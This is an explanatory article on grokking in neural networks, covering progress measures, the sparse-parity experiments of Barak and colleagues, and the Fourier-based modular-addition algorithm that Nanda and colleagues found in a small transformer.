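# Restricted loss and excluded loss: measuring hidden learning before a neural network generalises

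## Grokking and the flat stretch before a network generalises

Restricted loss and excluded loss measure what a neural network has learned at a given point in training. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) used them in *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* to study grokking, in which a network generalises to unseen data long after it has fitted its training data. A network that groks looks stuck for thousands of training steps, and then its performance on unseen data improves quickly. The two losses separate the part of the network's output that follows a general rule from the rest, so a researcher can track each part while the ordinary scores stay flat.

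### Loss, accuracy and weight decay

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training changes the weights step by step to bring the network's answers closer to the correct ones on a set of worked examples, called the training data. Researchers keep other examples, called the test data, out of training. A network can do well on the training data by storing the examples one at a time, as a pupil can recite a times table without being able to multiply. Such a network has memorised the training data, or overfitted, and does badly on the test data. A network that generalises does well on both.

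The networks discussed here choose from a fixed list of possible answers. For every input they produce one raw score per answer, and these scores are the logits. A function called softmax turns the logits $z$ into probabilities:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

With three possible answers and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities come to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

Accuracy is the share of inputs for which the correct answer has the highest logit. Cross-entropy loss is a finer measure. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, averaged over the inputs. In the example, the loss is 0.41 if the first answer is correct and 2.41 if the third is. A network with 113 possible answers and no information would give each a probability of 1/113, for a loss of $\ln 113 \approx 4.73$ and an accuracy just under 1%. The loss has no upper limit. If a network gives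 the correct answer a probability of one in a million, its loss on that input is 13.8. A test loss well above 4.73 therefore means that the network gives high probability to wrong answers.

Weight decay shrinks every weight a little at each training step. A weight keeps its size only if updates from the training examples offset the shrinkage, so weight decay favours solutions with small weights. It is a form of regularisation, the general name for methods that favour simpler solutions.

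In ordinary training, the training and test losses fall together at first. Then the test loss levels off or starts to rise while the training loss keeps falling, and most practitioners stop training there. In grokking, the training loss drops almost to zero, but the test accuracy stays near chance for a long time before rising sharply. The plateau is the period between when the network fits the training data and when its test accuracy improves.

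### The first report

A team mostly at OpenAI came across the effect by accident. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Do Machines ‘Grok’ Data?* (2024), a team member forgot to stop a training run before going on vacation, and by the time anyone looked, the network had become accurate on unseen data. The team took the word "grok" from the science-fiction author Robert A. Heinlein, who used it to mean understanding something so thoroughly that the observer becomes part of it.

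Power, Burda and colleagues published the result in *Grokking* in January 2022. They trained small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) to complete tables of binary operations, which take two symbols and return one. The operations included addition, subtraction and division modulo 97, polynomials such as $x^2 + xy + y^2$ modulo 97, and the composition of permutations of five objects. The network received each number or permutation as an arbitrary symbol, with no digits or internal structure to exploit. It trained on a random share of each table and had to fill in the remaining cells.

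The main example was division modulo 97, with half of the table as training data. Training accuracy came close to perfect in under 1,000 steps. Test accuracy barely improved until about step 100,000 and came close to perfect only near step 1,000,000. Test loss rose from around step 100 to around step 100,000 before it began to fall, so by that measure the network was getting worse for most of the time before test accuracy improved.

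Power and colleagues made that run deliberately extreme, switching weight decay off and allowing ten times their usual number of steps, to show how late generalisation can begin. In other experiments, they found that weight decay more than halved the amount of training data the network needed, compared with most of the other changes they tried. The amount of data also strongly affected how long generalisation took. For the permutation task, with between 25% and 30% of the table in training, each percentage point removed added 40–50% to the median time before the network generalised. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rose more nearly together. For one polynomial, $x^3 + xy^2 + y$, the network did not generalise within the allotted steps, even with 95% of the table in training.

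Researchers can thus switch grokking on and off. Pearce, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2023), in *Do Machine Learning Models Memorize or Generalize?*, trained over a thousand tiny networks to say whether the first three digits of a binary string contain an odd number of 1s. With too little weight decay, the networks stayed overfitted. With more, they memorised first and generalised later. With still more, training and test loss fell together, and beyond that the networks learned nothing. Grokking also occurs outside arithmetic. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on tasks with images, language and molecules, and removed it from the algorithmic tasks where it had first appeared. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and Gaussian processes, statistical models that don't use neural networks.

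### The modular-addition run

To see inside a network that groks, Nanda and colleagues trained one on modular addition, which is about the simplest task that shows the effect. Modular addition is addition on a clock face. On a 12-hour clock, 11 + 2 gives 1. Their main run used a clock with $P = 113$ positions, so 60 + 70 gives 17. This clock allows only 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions. They trained the network on 30% of them, about 3,830, and tested it on all the others, so the test scores have no sampling error.

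The network is a single-layer transformer. It takes three symbols, $a$, $b$ and "=", as input and outputs its answer at the position of "=". The data pass through four parts.

- The embedding is a lookup table. It replaces each number by a list of 128 values and adds a second list that marks the number's position in the question. Training sets all these values. At the start they are random, so nothing in the network places 5 next to 6.
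- Attention moves information between positions. Four attention heads each compute how much weight to give to $a$ and how much to $b$, and each adds a correspondingly weighted mixture to the list of values held at "=".
- The MLP (multilayer perceptron) works on that one list. Each of its 512 units takes a weighted sum of the values and passes the result on if it is positive, or passes on zero if it is negative.
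- The unembedding takes weighted sums of what comes out and so produces 113 logits, one for each possible answer.

The embedding and unembedding can only look up vectors and compute weighted sums, so any more complicated combination of $a$ and $b$ has to happen in attention or the MLP.

Nanda and colleagues trained this network for 40,000 epochs, or passes through the training data. They trained on the full batch, using all the training pairs at every step, so an epoch here is a single step. They used AdamW, a common variant of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each weight and applies weight decay separately, with a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1. With these settings, weight decay shrinks every weight by a thousandth at each step. Without gradient updates to offset this, a weight would fall to 37% of its size in 1,000 epochs, so the decay has ample time to act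 during a plateau of several thousand epochs.

In the main run, training accuracy reached 100% early, while test accuracy stayed low until around epoch 10,000 and then climbed to nearly 100%. Four more runs, differing only in random seed, behaved the same way. All five had finished memorising the training data by about epoch 1,400, but their test accuracy rose at different times.

The setting sits in a fairly narrow window. With 60% or more of the pairs in training the network generalised at once, and with 10% or 20% it had not done so after 40,000 epochs. Without weight decay it memorised and stayed there. That last result looks hard to square with the showpiece run of Power and colleagues, which grokked with no weight decay at all. Nanda and colleagues suspect that sudden spikes in the loss, which other researchers had observed in runs of that kind, can act as a hidden form of regularisation.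 They offer this as speculation. (Dropout, which switches off random units during training, also led to grokking in some of their runs, so weight decay is one sufficient pressure among several.)

### Writing a table as a sum of waves

The analysis of this network depends on the discrete Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. Take the numbers 5, 2, 1, 4 at the positions $x = 0, 1, 2, 3$. Their average is 3. A cosine that completes one cycle in four positions has the values 1, 0, −1, 0, and the matching sine has the values 0, 1, 0, −1. The list is then exactly

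$$3 + 2\cos\left(\frac{2\pi x}{4}\right) - \sin\left(\frac{2\pi x}{4}\right)$$

At $x = 1$, for instance, this gives 3 + 0 − 1 = 2. The remaining wave, the fast alternation 1, −1, 1, −1, has a coefficient of 0 for this list. The transform turns the four numbers into four coefficients (3, 2, −1 and 0) and loses nothing, because the original list can be recovered from them. A wave's frequency is the number of cycles it completes over the list.

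A table can also be written as a sum of products, each multiplying a wave along the rows by a wave along the columns. Suppose a 4 × 4 table holds $\cos(2\pi(a+b)/4)$ in row $a$ and column $b$. Because $\cos(u+v) = \cos u \cos v - \sin u \sin v$, two wave products reproduce all sixteen entries. A table of sixteen arbitrary numbers would generally need all sixteen products. In the modular-addition network, the logits for any one answer form a table of this kind, with 113 rows for $a$ and 113 columns for $b$. A pattern that depends only on the sum $a + b$ can need very few wave products, while a record of thousands of unrelated examples would generally need many. Restricted loss and excluded loss both rely on that difference.

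### Steady progress or a lucky find

According to one early explanation, the network drifts at random between epoch 1,400 and epoch 10,000 of the main run until it happens to find a general solution. Millidge (2022) argued in *Grokking Grokking* that a network with far more weights than it needs can fit the training data perfectly in a vast number of ways, and that with enough spare weights these perfect fits form one connected surface. On this account, training carries the network to a more or less random point on the surface, where most points overfit. The gradient is now zero, so only noise moves the weights. (Stochastic gradient descent, the usual training method, uses a random handful of examples for each step, which makes every step slightly erratic.) The weights diffuse across the surface until, perhaps much later, they reach a region that matches the true function. Weight decay shortens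 the search because it keeps the weights near zero, where Millidge assumed that the general solutions lie.

Millidge called all this mostly speculative intuition. It does account for the long wait, and it fits the finding of Power and colleagues that some added noise helped generalisation. But a random walk that enters a good region should also be able to leave it, and networks that have grokked rarely lose the ability to generalise. Millidge addressed this gap in *Addendum to Grokking Grokking* (2023). He argued that noise moves the weights more where the loss surface curves sharply, so they drift towards flatter regions, and that flat regions also take up more of the space and tend to generalise better. This gives the walk an average direction, which it lacked in the original post.

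The case for noise playing a role is weaker. In their main run, Nanda and colleagues trained the network on the full batch, so sampling noise could not have moved its weights along the plateau, and the network still grokked.

Weight decay is the obvious candidate for what changes the network during the flat stretch, since it keeps acting on the weights after the training loss has bottomed out. *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, a later mathematical paper, formalises this idea for very weak weight decay of strength $\lambda$. Under its assumptions, the network first fits the training data quickly, as if there were no decay. Then, after a time of order $1/\lambda$, the weights begin to drift slowly along the surface of solutions in the direction that makes them smaller. This agrees with Nanda and colleagues' observation that weaker weight decay delays grokking.

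However, the weights could shrink steadily for thousands of epochs without containing anything like a rule for addition until the very end. If the original random-walk picture is right, the network is generally no closer to such a rule at epoch 5,000 than at epoch 1,400. If the network instead makes progress during the plateau, a partly built rule is already at work in it at epoch 5,000 but does not show up in the test scores.

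## How loss and accuracy can miss a solution that is forming

Test loss and accuracy can fail to reveal a partly learned rule when memorisation pushes the output towards wrong answers more strongly than the rule pushes it towards correct ones. A small constructed example shows how.

### A general part and a memorised part

Suppose a network chooses among 113 answers and its logits are the sum of two parts. The general part adds $g$ to the correct answer's logit on every input. The memorised part adds $m$ to the correct answer's logit on training inputs, and to one wrong answer's logit on test inputs, where it has no stored answer. All other logits are zero.

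On a training input, the correct answer has a logit of $m+g$ and the other 112 answers have zero, so the loss is

$$L_{\text{train}} = \ln\left(1 + 112\,e^{-(m+g)}\right)$$

On a test input, the correct answer has $g$, one wrong answer has $m$ and the other 111 have zero:

$$L_{\text{test}} = \ln\left(e^{g} + e^{m} + 111\right) - g$$

Now let the general part gradually take over from the memorised part, with $m+g$ fixed at 20.

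| $(m, g)$ | Training loss | Test accuracy | Test loss | Loss of the general part alone | Loss of the memorised part alone, on training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (20, 0) | $2.3\times10^{-7}$ | 0% | 20 | 4.73 | $2.3\times10^{-7}$ |
| (15, 5) | $2.3\times10^{-7}$ | 0% | 10 | 0.56 | $3.4\times10^{-5}$ |
| (12, 8) | $2.3\times10^{-7}$ | 0% | 4.0 | 0.037 | $6.9\times10^{-4}$ |
| (8, 12) | $2.3\times10^{-7}$ | 100% | 0.019 | $6.9\times10^{-4}$ | 0.037 |
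| (0, 20) | $2.3\times10^{-7}$ | 100% | $2.3\times10^{-7}$ | $2.3\times10^{-7}$ | 4.73 |

The training loss depends only on $m+g$, which stays constant, so the loss never changes. Test accuracy depends only on which of $m$ and $g$ is larger, so it stays at 0% until $g$ exceeds $m$ and then jumps to 100%. At $m=12$ and $g=8$, the network gets every test question wrong, although the general part alone would give the correct answer a probability of 96%.

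The test loss is more informative here, because it falls from 20 to 4.0 while accuracy stays at zero, and 4.0 is already below 4.73, the loss of a network with no information. But the test loss can also fail to show the change, because it is almost exactly $m-g$ as long as $m$ is well above $g$. If the network moves from (15, 0) to (20, 5), the test loss stays at 15, while the loss of the general part alone falls from 4.73 to 0.56. If $m$ rose to 22 instead of 20, the test loss would rise to 17, and the network would seem to get worse. The training loss does fall between (15, 0) and (20, 5), from $3.4\times10^{-5}$ to $1.6\times10^{-9}$, but further memorisation could lower it just as much without any general part.

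In this example a researcher could recover $m$ and $g$ by combining the two losses, since one depends on their sum and the other on their difference. That works only because the example is so simple, and it isn't meant to model the modular-addition run. In a trained network both parts vary from input to input, memorisation can raise many wrong logits at once, and $m+g$ need not stay at 20. The logits also aren't already separated into the two parts. Restricted loss and excluded loss are attempts to separate them in a real network, and so to measure the quantities in the last two columns of the table.

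### Scores with a threshold

Accuracy hides more than loss does because it has a threshold, and an answer that just misses the threshold scores the same as one that is far off. Zhao (2026) states the general point as a proposition in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning. Suppose a quantity $s$ improves smoothly with training or model size, and a benchmark reports 1 if $s$ is at least $\tau$ and 0 otherwise. The reported score then jumps when $s$ crosses $\tau$, however slowly $s$ is improving.

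Suppose the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.01 to 0.45 on every test input. Accuracy can still be zero, as Zhao notes, if one wrong answer on each input keeps a slightly higher probability. The cross-entropy loss would fall from 4.6 to 0.8.

Test accuracy averages over thousands of inputs, each with its own crossing point. It rises gradually if the inputs cross at different times, and jumps only if most of them cross at about the same time, as in the constructed example, where $m$ and $g$ are the same for every input. The measured grokking delay also depends on the accuracy threshold used to date generalisation. Zhao points out that using 99% instead of 95% can change the reported delay for the same run.

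The same question comes up with large language models. Nanda and colleagues cite work by Jason Wei and others in which scores on many benchmarks jump as models get larger, while cross-entropy loss falls smoothly, and they add that the smooth loss curve doesn't explain the jumps. According to Zhao, a jump can come from a new mechanism inside the model, from a threshold in the score, or from both. To tell these apart, a researcher needs to track the mechanism with a measure other than the score that jumped.

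Accuracy's threshold can't fully explain why progress is hidden in grokking, because test loss has no threshold and it also stayed high throughout the plateau in the modular-addition run. The two-part example shows that progress is possible while test loss is high and flat, but it gives no evidence that progress took place. That evidence came from a different task, in a paper that also introduced the term "progress measures".

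### Learning a sparse parity

In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (July 2022), Barak, Edelman and colleagues trained networks on a problem called sparse parity. Each input is a list of $n$ random signs, each +1 or −1. The label is the product of the signs at $k$ hidden positions. With $n = 50$ and $k = 3$, the hidden positions might be 4, 17 and 31. If the signs there are −1, +1 and −1, the label is +1, whatever the other 47 signs are. The network must learn from labelled examples which positions matter.

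About twenty examples contain enough information to identify the hidden set, because each one rules out about half of the remaining candidates. Finding the set is computationally hard, because there are 19,600 ways to choose three positions out of 50 and a learner that tests them one at a time can't tell when it is close. The product of the signs at a nearly correct choice, such as positions 4, 17 and 32, matches the label exactly half the time, as does the product at three wrong positions. Known lower bounds show that gradient descent with noisy gradients, whatever the architecture, needs a number of steps that grows at least as fast as a power of $n$ whose exponent is proportional to $k$.

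In the main experiments, the networks received fresh random examples at every step. They had no fixed training set to memorise, so memorisation could not hide a general solution, and training loss and test loss measured the same thing. A plateau in this setting therefore needs a different explanation from the one in the constructed example.

Barak and colleagues tried fifteen main network designs, from single neurons with unusual activation functions to MLPs with 1,000 units, on problems with up to 30 signs and $k$ up to 4. They also varied the loss function, the distribution of the starting weights, and the batch size, which ranged from 1 to 1,024. In every combination, at least a fifth of the runs at the best learning rate reached 100% accuracy within 100,000 steps. A small transformer also succeeded, though less reliably.

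With almost all of these designs, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then dropped quickly. The exception was wide MLPs whose units raise their input to the $k$-th power. When these were trained with large batches, their error fell steadily from the start, so the task itself does not make a plateau unavoidable.

### Evidence against random search

One possible explanation is that the network moves at random until it happens to find the right set, much as in the random-walk account of grokking. Barak and colleagues first tested this by looking only at how long training took.

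The probability that a randomly initialised network starts near a correct solution shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows, so a blind search through the weights should take exponentially long. On small problems, the measured times grew only as a power of $n$, with an exponent that depended on $k$. These times alone don't rule out a search that tries sets of $k$ positions at random, which also takes about $n^k$ attempts. But it would be odd for a network to search this way, since nothing in its architecture or starting weights favours functions of only $k$ inputs. Other results also count against it.

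If each attempt within a run had the same chance of success, about 7% of runs would finish in under a tenth of the median time, or some 67,000 in a million. Barak and colleagues ran a million trials, and none finished far ahead of the median.

The starting weights also largely determined the finishing time. Networks trained from the same starting weights on different random examples had similar loss curves and finishing times. If noise in the examples had led the network to the answer by luck, those times would have varied widely.

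Barak and colleagues increased the network's width to as many as three million neurons, and training times levelled off. The main benefit of the extra width was that fewer runs took exceptionally long. If the network were searching for the set, a thousand times as many neurons should have found it much sooner, because a wide network could in principle run many searches in parallel.

They also considered whether the networks had learned to carry out Gaussian elimination, an exact method that solves parity quickly when all the labels are correct but fails when some are wrong. An MLP with 100 units still learned the 50-sign problem after they flipped 49% of the labels at random.

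### The signal in the gradient

Barak and colleagues then looked for a signal that could guide training while the error was flat. They began with a single neuron that adds up all $n$ signs, with every weight equal to 1, and outputs the total if it is positive and zero otherwise. Its loss is minus the label times the output, so the loss falls when the two agree. Write $x_i$ for the sign at position $i$ and $y$ for the label. Averaged over all possible inputs, the gradient for weight $i$ is

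$$-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\,y\,x_i\,\mathbf{1}\left(\textstyle\sum_j x_j \ge 0\right)\right]$$

where the last factor is 1 if at least half of the signs are positive and 0 otherwise.

The label $y$ is a product of $k$ signs, and any sign multiplied by itself gives 1. Multiplying $y$ by $x_i$ therefore leaves a product of $k-1$ signs if position $i$ belongs to the hidden set, and $k+1$ signs if it is irrelevant. The gradient for position $i$ measures how strongly a majority vote over all the signs correlates with this product. When $k$ is small compared with $n$, the majority vote correlates more strongly with the shorter products.

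With five signs, two of them relevant, the average gradient is −3/16 for each relevant weight and +1/16 for each irrelevant one. Gradient descent moves weights against the gradient, so it raises the two relevant weights and lowers the other three at a third of the speed. The gradient already distinguishes the relevant positions at the first step, even though this neuron can't compute a parity with any weights.

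Barak and colleagues call the difference a Fourier gap, because products of signs play the role in the Fourier analysis of functions of signs that waves play for lists of numbers. A function has a gap of $\gamma$ at the hidden set if it correlates more strongly, by at least $\gamma$, with every product of $k-1$ hidden positions than with every product of all $k$ hidden positions and one extra position. For the majority vote, $\gamma$ shrinks in proportion to $n^{-(k-1)/2}$. Detecting a gap of that size against sampling noise takes roughly $1/\gamma^2$ examples, or about $n^{k-1}$. For $n = 50$ and $k = 3$, that is 2,500 examples, ignoring constants and logarithms.

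A small batch gives a gradient that is mostly noise, but the gap pushes the relevant weights in the same direction at every step. After $t$ steps, a steady push of size $\beta$ has moved a weight by about $\beta t$, while noise of size $\sigma$ has moved it by about $\sigma\sqrt{t}$, so the push eventually dominates. On this account, the weights take a random walk during the plateau, but they drift towards the solution from the beginning.

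The proof covers fewer cases than the experiments do. Barak and colleagues proved that a two-layer MLP learns sparse parity when $k$ is even, all the weights start at +1 or −1, and each batch has on the order of $n^k$ examples. Batches this large make the relevant positions stand out after a single step. In the experiments, training succeeded even with one example per batch. For other starting weights and activation functions, the support comes from exact numerical calculations on small problems, which found gaps of similar size. In a neuron with a sine activation, the gap also grew during training, which the theory does not predict.

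### Why the error stays flat

Barak and colleagues worked out exactly why the error doesn't fall steadily as an idealised network drifts towards the solution. The network divides the $n$ signs into $k$ equal groups, each containing one relevant position, then takes a weighted sum within each group and multiplies the $k$ sums together. They studied it under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps and the exact average gradient, so the only randomness in training comes from the starting weights.

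In this network, the average gradient is zero for every irrelevant weight. Each relevant weight grows at a rate equal to the product of the other relevant weights. If they all start at 1, they stay equal to one another, and their common value $v$ follows

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = v^{k-1}$$

For $k = 3$ the solution is $v = 1/(1-t)$, which grows slowly at first and becomes infinite at $t = 1$. Suppose each group has 10,000 signs. The irrelevant signs in a group add up to a random total of typical size 100, which outweighs the relevant sign until $v$ is also about 100. The error at each point follows from the chance that the random total exceeds $v$.

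| Time $t$ | Relevant weight $v$ | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50.0% |
| 0.90 | 10 | 50.0% |
| 0.97 | 33 | 49.1% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 34.1% |
| 0.997 | 333 | 0.1% |

The relevant weights grow throughout training, but almost all of the improvement in the error comes in the last 3% of the time. The theorem shows that, for any $k \ge 3$, gradient flow spends a share of its time before convergence with an error of at least 49%, and this share approaches 100% as the number of signs grows. The share left after the error drops below 49% is at most of order $(n/k)^{1-k/2}$. In small problems the plateau takes up a smaller share of the time, roughly 70% with 100 signs per group and $k = 3$.

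The theorem concerns the error, which has a threshold because it depends only on the sign of the output. The average loss in this idealised network is $-v^3$, so it falls from the start, but the fall would be hard to see in practice. At $v = 10$ the average loss is −1,000, while the loss on a single input is typically about a million in size, so detecting the change would take more than a million examples.

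In the parity networks, progress stays hidden only because the solution is still too weak, compared with the irrelevant inputs, to affect many answers. This differs from the constructed example with 113 answers, where a strong memorised part overrode the general part.

Both obstacles can arise when training examples are limited. Barak and colleagues trained an MLP with 100 units on fixed training sets of different sizes, going over the same examples many times. With a large set, training and test error fell together. With a very small one, the network never generalised, and with sizes in between, it grokked. More weight decay let it generalise from smaller training sets, but too much stopped it from learning at all.

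### What counts as a progress measure

Barak and colleagues define a progress measure as any function $\rho$ of the training state that helps predict when training will succeed. Formally, $\rho(\theta_t)$ and the remaining time $t_c - t$ must be statistically dependent, where $\theta_t$ is the network's weights at step $t$ and $t_c$ is the step at which it solves the task.

Having a progress measure is a weak requirement. The only training methods without one are those with memoryless finishing times, where nothing about the current state helps to predict how much longer training will take. Rolling a die until it shows a six is memoryless, since after fifty failures the expected wait is the same as at the start. Drawing a random set of positions at each step would be memoryless too. Barak and colleagues give the example of a program that goes through all the possible sets in a fixed order.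 The number of steps it has taken is a progress measure, because it helps to predict the remaining time, but the program has no part of the answer until it reaches the right set. They present their own measures as further evidence against memoryless search and as a first exploration of how to quantify progress, not as extra proof that Fourier gaps drive the learning.

They tracked several quantities in the parity networks. One was the Fourier gap over the course of training. Another was the set of weights on the relevant positions, which grew during the plateau. The loss began to fall visibly only once those weights were larger than all the irrelevant ones. Both quantities require the researcher to know the hidden set in advance. They also tried one that doesn't, the largest distance that any weight has moved from its starting value:

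$$\rho = \max_i \left| w_{t,i} - w_{0,i} \right|$$

Noise alone makes this distance grow, so growth by itself is weak evidence that a solution is forming. Over $t$ training steps, noise moves the weights roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{t}$, while a steady push moves them in proportion to $t$. Barak and colleagues found that the distance curve was clearly different from that of an unbiased random walk, even while loss and accuracy were flat. They did not try to model the curve mathematically.

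Barak and colleagues' formal definition of a progress measure requires only that the quantity carry some information about the remaining time. Nanda and colleagues also require it to vary more smoothly than performance, to change before performance jumps, and to have a causal link to the jump. The step counter of the program that goes through a list would fail this stricter definition, because counting steps does nothing to produce the answer.

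Barak and colleagues chose a measure suggested by a mathematical analysis of the gradient. Nanda and colleagues had no such analysis for a transformer learning modular addition. They worked out how a trained network computes its answers, then looked for traces of that computation earlier in training.

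## The algorithm a small transformer learns for modular addition

In the fully trained network from their main run, Nanda and colleagues found an algorithm they called Fourier multiplication. The network represents numbers as rotations and adds two numbers by composing their rotations.

### Addition as rotation

On a 12-hour clock, each hour is 30° further round, so 11 is at 330° and 2 is at 60°. Rotating through both angles gives 390°, which points the same way as 30°, the position of 1. A full turn returns to the same direction, so the wrap-around needs no separate step.

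The modular-addition network places the numbers on several circles, each with 113 positions, with the numbers going round each circle at a different speed. At frequency $k$, the number $a$ is at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$, so counting from 0 to 113 goes round the circle exactly $k$ times. For each frequency, the computation runs as follows.

1. The embedding supplies the coordinates of the two points: $\cos(wa)$, $\sin(wa)$, $\cos(wb)$ and $\sin(wb)$.
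2. Attention and the MLP form products of these and combine them into the coordinates of the point for the sum:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

3. For every candidate answer $c$, the output layer rotates back by $c$:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

4. The output layer adds up these values over all the frequencies, and the total is the logit for $c$.

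Weighted sums alone can't carry out step 2, because it multiplies a quantity that depends on $a$ by one that depends on $b$. Step 3 also contains products, but $\cos(wc)$ and $\sin(wc)$ are fixed for each candidate $c$, so the output layer can store them as weights.

A cosine reaches its maximum of 1 only when its angle is a whole number of turns. Since 113 is prime, this happens for only one candidate, $c = a+b$ modulo 113. For 60 + 70, that candidate is 17.

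### Why the network needs several frequencies

A single frequency is enough in principle, but it barely separates the correct answer from the runner-up. At frequency 14, each step on the clock covers 14/113 of a turn, so eight steps cover 112/113, almost a full turn. The candidate eight positions from the correct answer therefore gets a cosine of 0.998, compared with 1 for the correct answer. For every other frequency, a candidate at some other distance gets the same cosine.

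The main network uses frequencies 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52, and the table gives their cosines at four distances from the correct answer. Frequency 14 has a false peak at distance 8, which adding frequency 35 removes because its cosine there is −0.990. Frequency 35 doesn't help at distance 16, where both cosines are above 0.96, but the cosine for frequency 52 is negative there.

| Distance | 14 | 35 | 41 | 42 | 52 | Sum |
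|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| 1 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −0.651 | −0.692 | −0.969 | −1.97 |
| 8 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 0.819 | 0.986 | −0.418 | 1.40 |
| 16 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 0.341 | 0.945 | −0.651 | 2.59 |

(The paper prints −0.56 for frequency 52 at distance 16, but the cosine is −0.65. It also misprints the first identity above, with $\cos(wa)$ twice in the first product.)

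With equal weights, the highest total for any wrong answer is 2.59, so the correct answer leads by 2.41. With one frequency, it leads by 0.0015. To get a lead of 16 in the logits, the network would have to multiply a single cosine by more than 10,000, but the five-frequency sum by only about 7. Weight decay penalises large weights, so using several frequencies gives a confident answer with a much smaller penalty.

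The number of frequencies can stay small even on a large clock. In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) proved a bound for frequencies drawn at random and added with equal weights. On a clock with 113 positions, four frequencies give a lead of more than 0.4 with probability at least one half. The number required grows with the logarithm of the clock size, and the number of frequencies in their trained networks grew at about that rate.

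### Reading the algorithm off the weights

Nanda and colleagues needed evidence that the network uses this algorithm, because they had not designed it or trained the network towards it. They began with the embedding, which assigns 128 values to each number. They took the Fourier transform of each value over the 113 numbers, then measured the overall strength of each frequency. There are 56 distinct frequencies, because a cosine at $k$ and one at $113-k$ agree at every whole number. Only six had appreciable strength, and later parts of the network make significant use of only five of those, which are called the key frequencies.

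The output weights have the same structure. The network computes its logits from the MLP's neurons almost entirely through one table of weights, with a row for each of the 113 answers and a column for each of the 512 neurons. (A connection also carries values around the MLP, but cutting it leaves accuracy unchanged.) A table of this size could combine the neurons in up to 113 independent ways, but this one is close to rank 10, meaning that it uses little more than ten. These ten combinations correspond to a cosine and a sine in $c$ at each of the five key frequencies, and the remainder has less than 0.55% of the table's overall size.

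If the network uses Fourier multiplication, each of these ten combinations of neurons should equal $\cos(w(a+b))$ or $\sin(w(a+b))$, up to a scale factor. For the cosine at frequency 14, Nanda and colleagues measured

$$44.6\cos(wa)\cos(wb) - 43.6\sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$

plus smaller terms. The identity requires the two coefficients to be equal in size and opposite in sign, and they nearly are. Across the ten combinations, a single cosine or sine of $w(a+b)$ explains between 93.2% and 98.2% of the variance. (An approximation explains 95% of the variance of a set of numbers if its squared errors add up to 5% of the numbers' squared deviations from their mean.)

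The whole set of logits fits the pattern about as well. A sum of five cosines $\cos(w(a+b-c))$, with only the five coefficients fitted to the data, explains 95% of the variance across about 1.4 million logits (113 candidate answers for each of 12,769 questions).

This cosine form would be weak evidence on its own. Any logits that depend only on how far $c$ is from $a+b$, in either direction, are a sum of these cosines over all 56 frequencies, plus a constant, however the network computes them. But success at the task doesn't guarantee that five frequencies are enough, or that the same five appear in the embedding, the neurons and the output weights.

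A single key frequency also describes most individual neurons well. Nanda and colleagues fitted each neuron's activation with sines and cosines of $wa$ and $wb$ at one key frequency, and products of two of them. For 433 of the 512 neurons (84.6%), the best fit explains over 85% of the variance. The neurons fall into groups by frequency, such as the 44 neurons for frequency 14, and each group affects the logits almost only through waves of its own frequency.

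Attention already computes some of the products. Each head's weight on $a$ is approximately one half plus a wave in $a$ minus the same wave in $b$. The head multiplies this weight by values it reads from the embedding, so a wave in $b$ can multiply a wave in $a$. Two heads do this, one at frequency 35 and one at frequency 52. The other two have opposite patterns that cancel, so together they strengthen the key frequencies without multiplying them. The products for frequencies 14, 41 and 42 must therefore come from the MLP.

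### Removing parts of the finished network

A formula can closely fit a network's activity even when the network's answer doesn't depend on what the formula describes. Nanda and colleagues checked for this with ablations, removing or replacing part of the computation and measuring the loss again. Their main results for the finished network are below.

| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | $2.4\times10^{-7}$ |
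| Replace the 433 regular neurons with their fitted formulas | $2.5\times10^{-7}$ |
| Keep only the $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$ terms in the neurons | $5.5\times10^{-8}$ |
| Keep only the ten key combinations of neurons | $1.2\times10^{-7}$ |
| Remove the ten key combinations of neurons | 5.27 |
| Keep only the key frequencies in the logits | $7.2\times10^{-8}$ |

Removing the ten key combinations raises the loss above 4.73, the loss of a network with no information, so what remains favours wrong answers. This suggests that the periodic structure is not a by-product of some other method, since that method should still work after the structure is removed.

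The opposite ablation shows that the key frequencies are sufficient. Keeping only their part of the logits cuts the loss by 70%, so the rest of the logits was slightly harmful. The gain is small in practical terms, because the network was already almost certain of every answer. Raising the correct answer's lead in the logits by about 1.2 would have the same effect.

Nanda and colleagues also removed each of the 56 frequencies from the logits, one at a time. The loss rose significantly for each of the five key frequencies and for none of the others, so the network doesn't simply break whenever any frequency is missing. Ablations inside a network can also mislead by giving later layers values that never occurred in training. Removing frequencies from the logits avoids this problem, because the logits are the final output and only weighted sums lie between the neurons and the logits.

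The result holds for the other four random seeds, but the key frequencies differ. Each of those networks has three or four key frequencies, such as 40, 44 and 53 in one and 2, 9, 19 and 31 in another. Removing them from the logits raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, and removing everything else lowered it from about $2\times10^{-7}$ to about $6\times10^{-8}$. Because the frequencies differ between runs, a researcher applying the same ablations to checkpoints saved during training can't reuse the key frequencies from another run.

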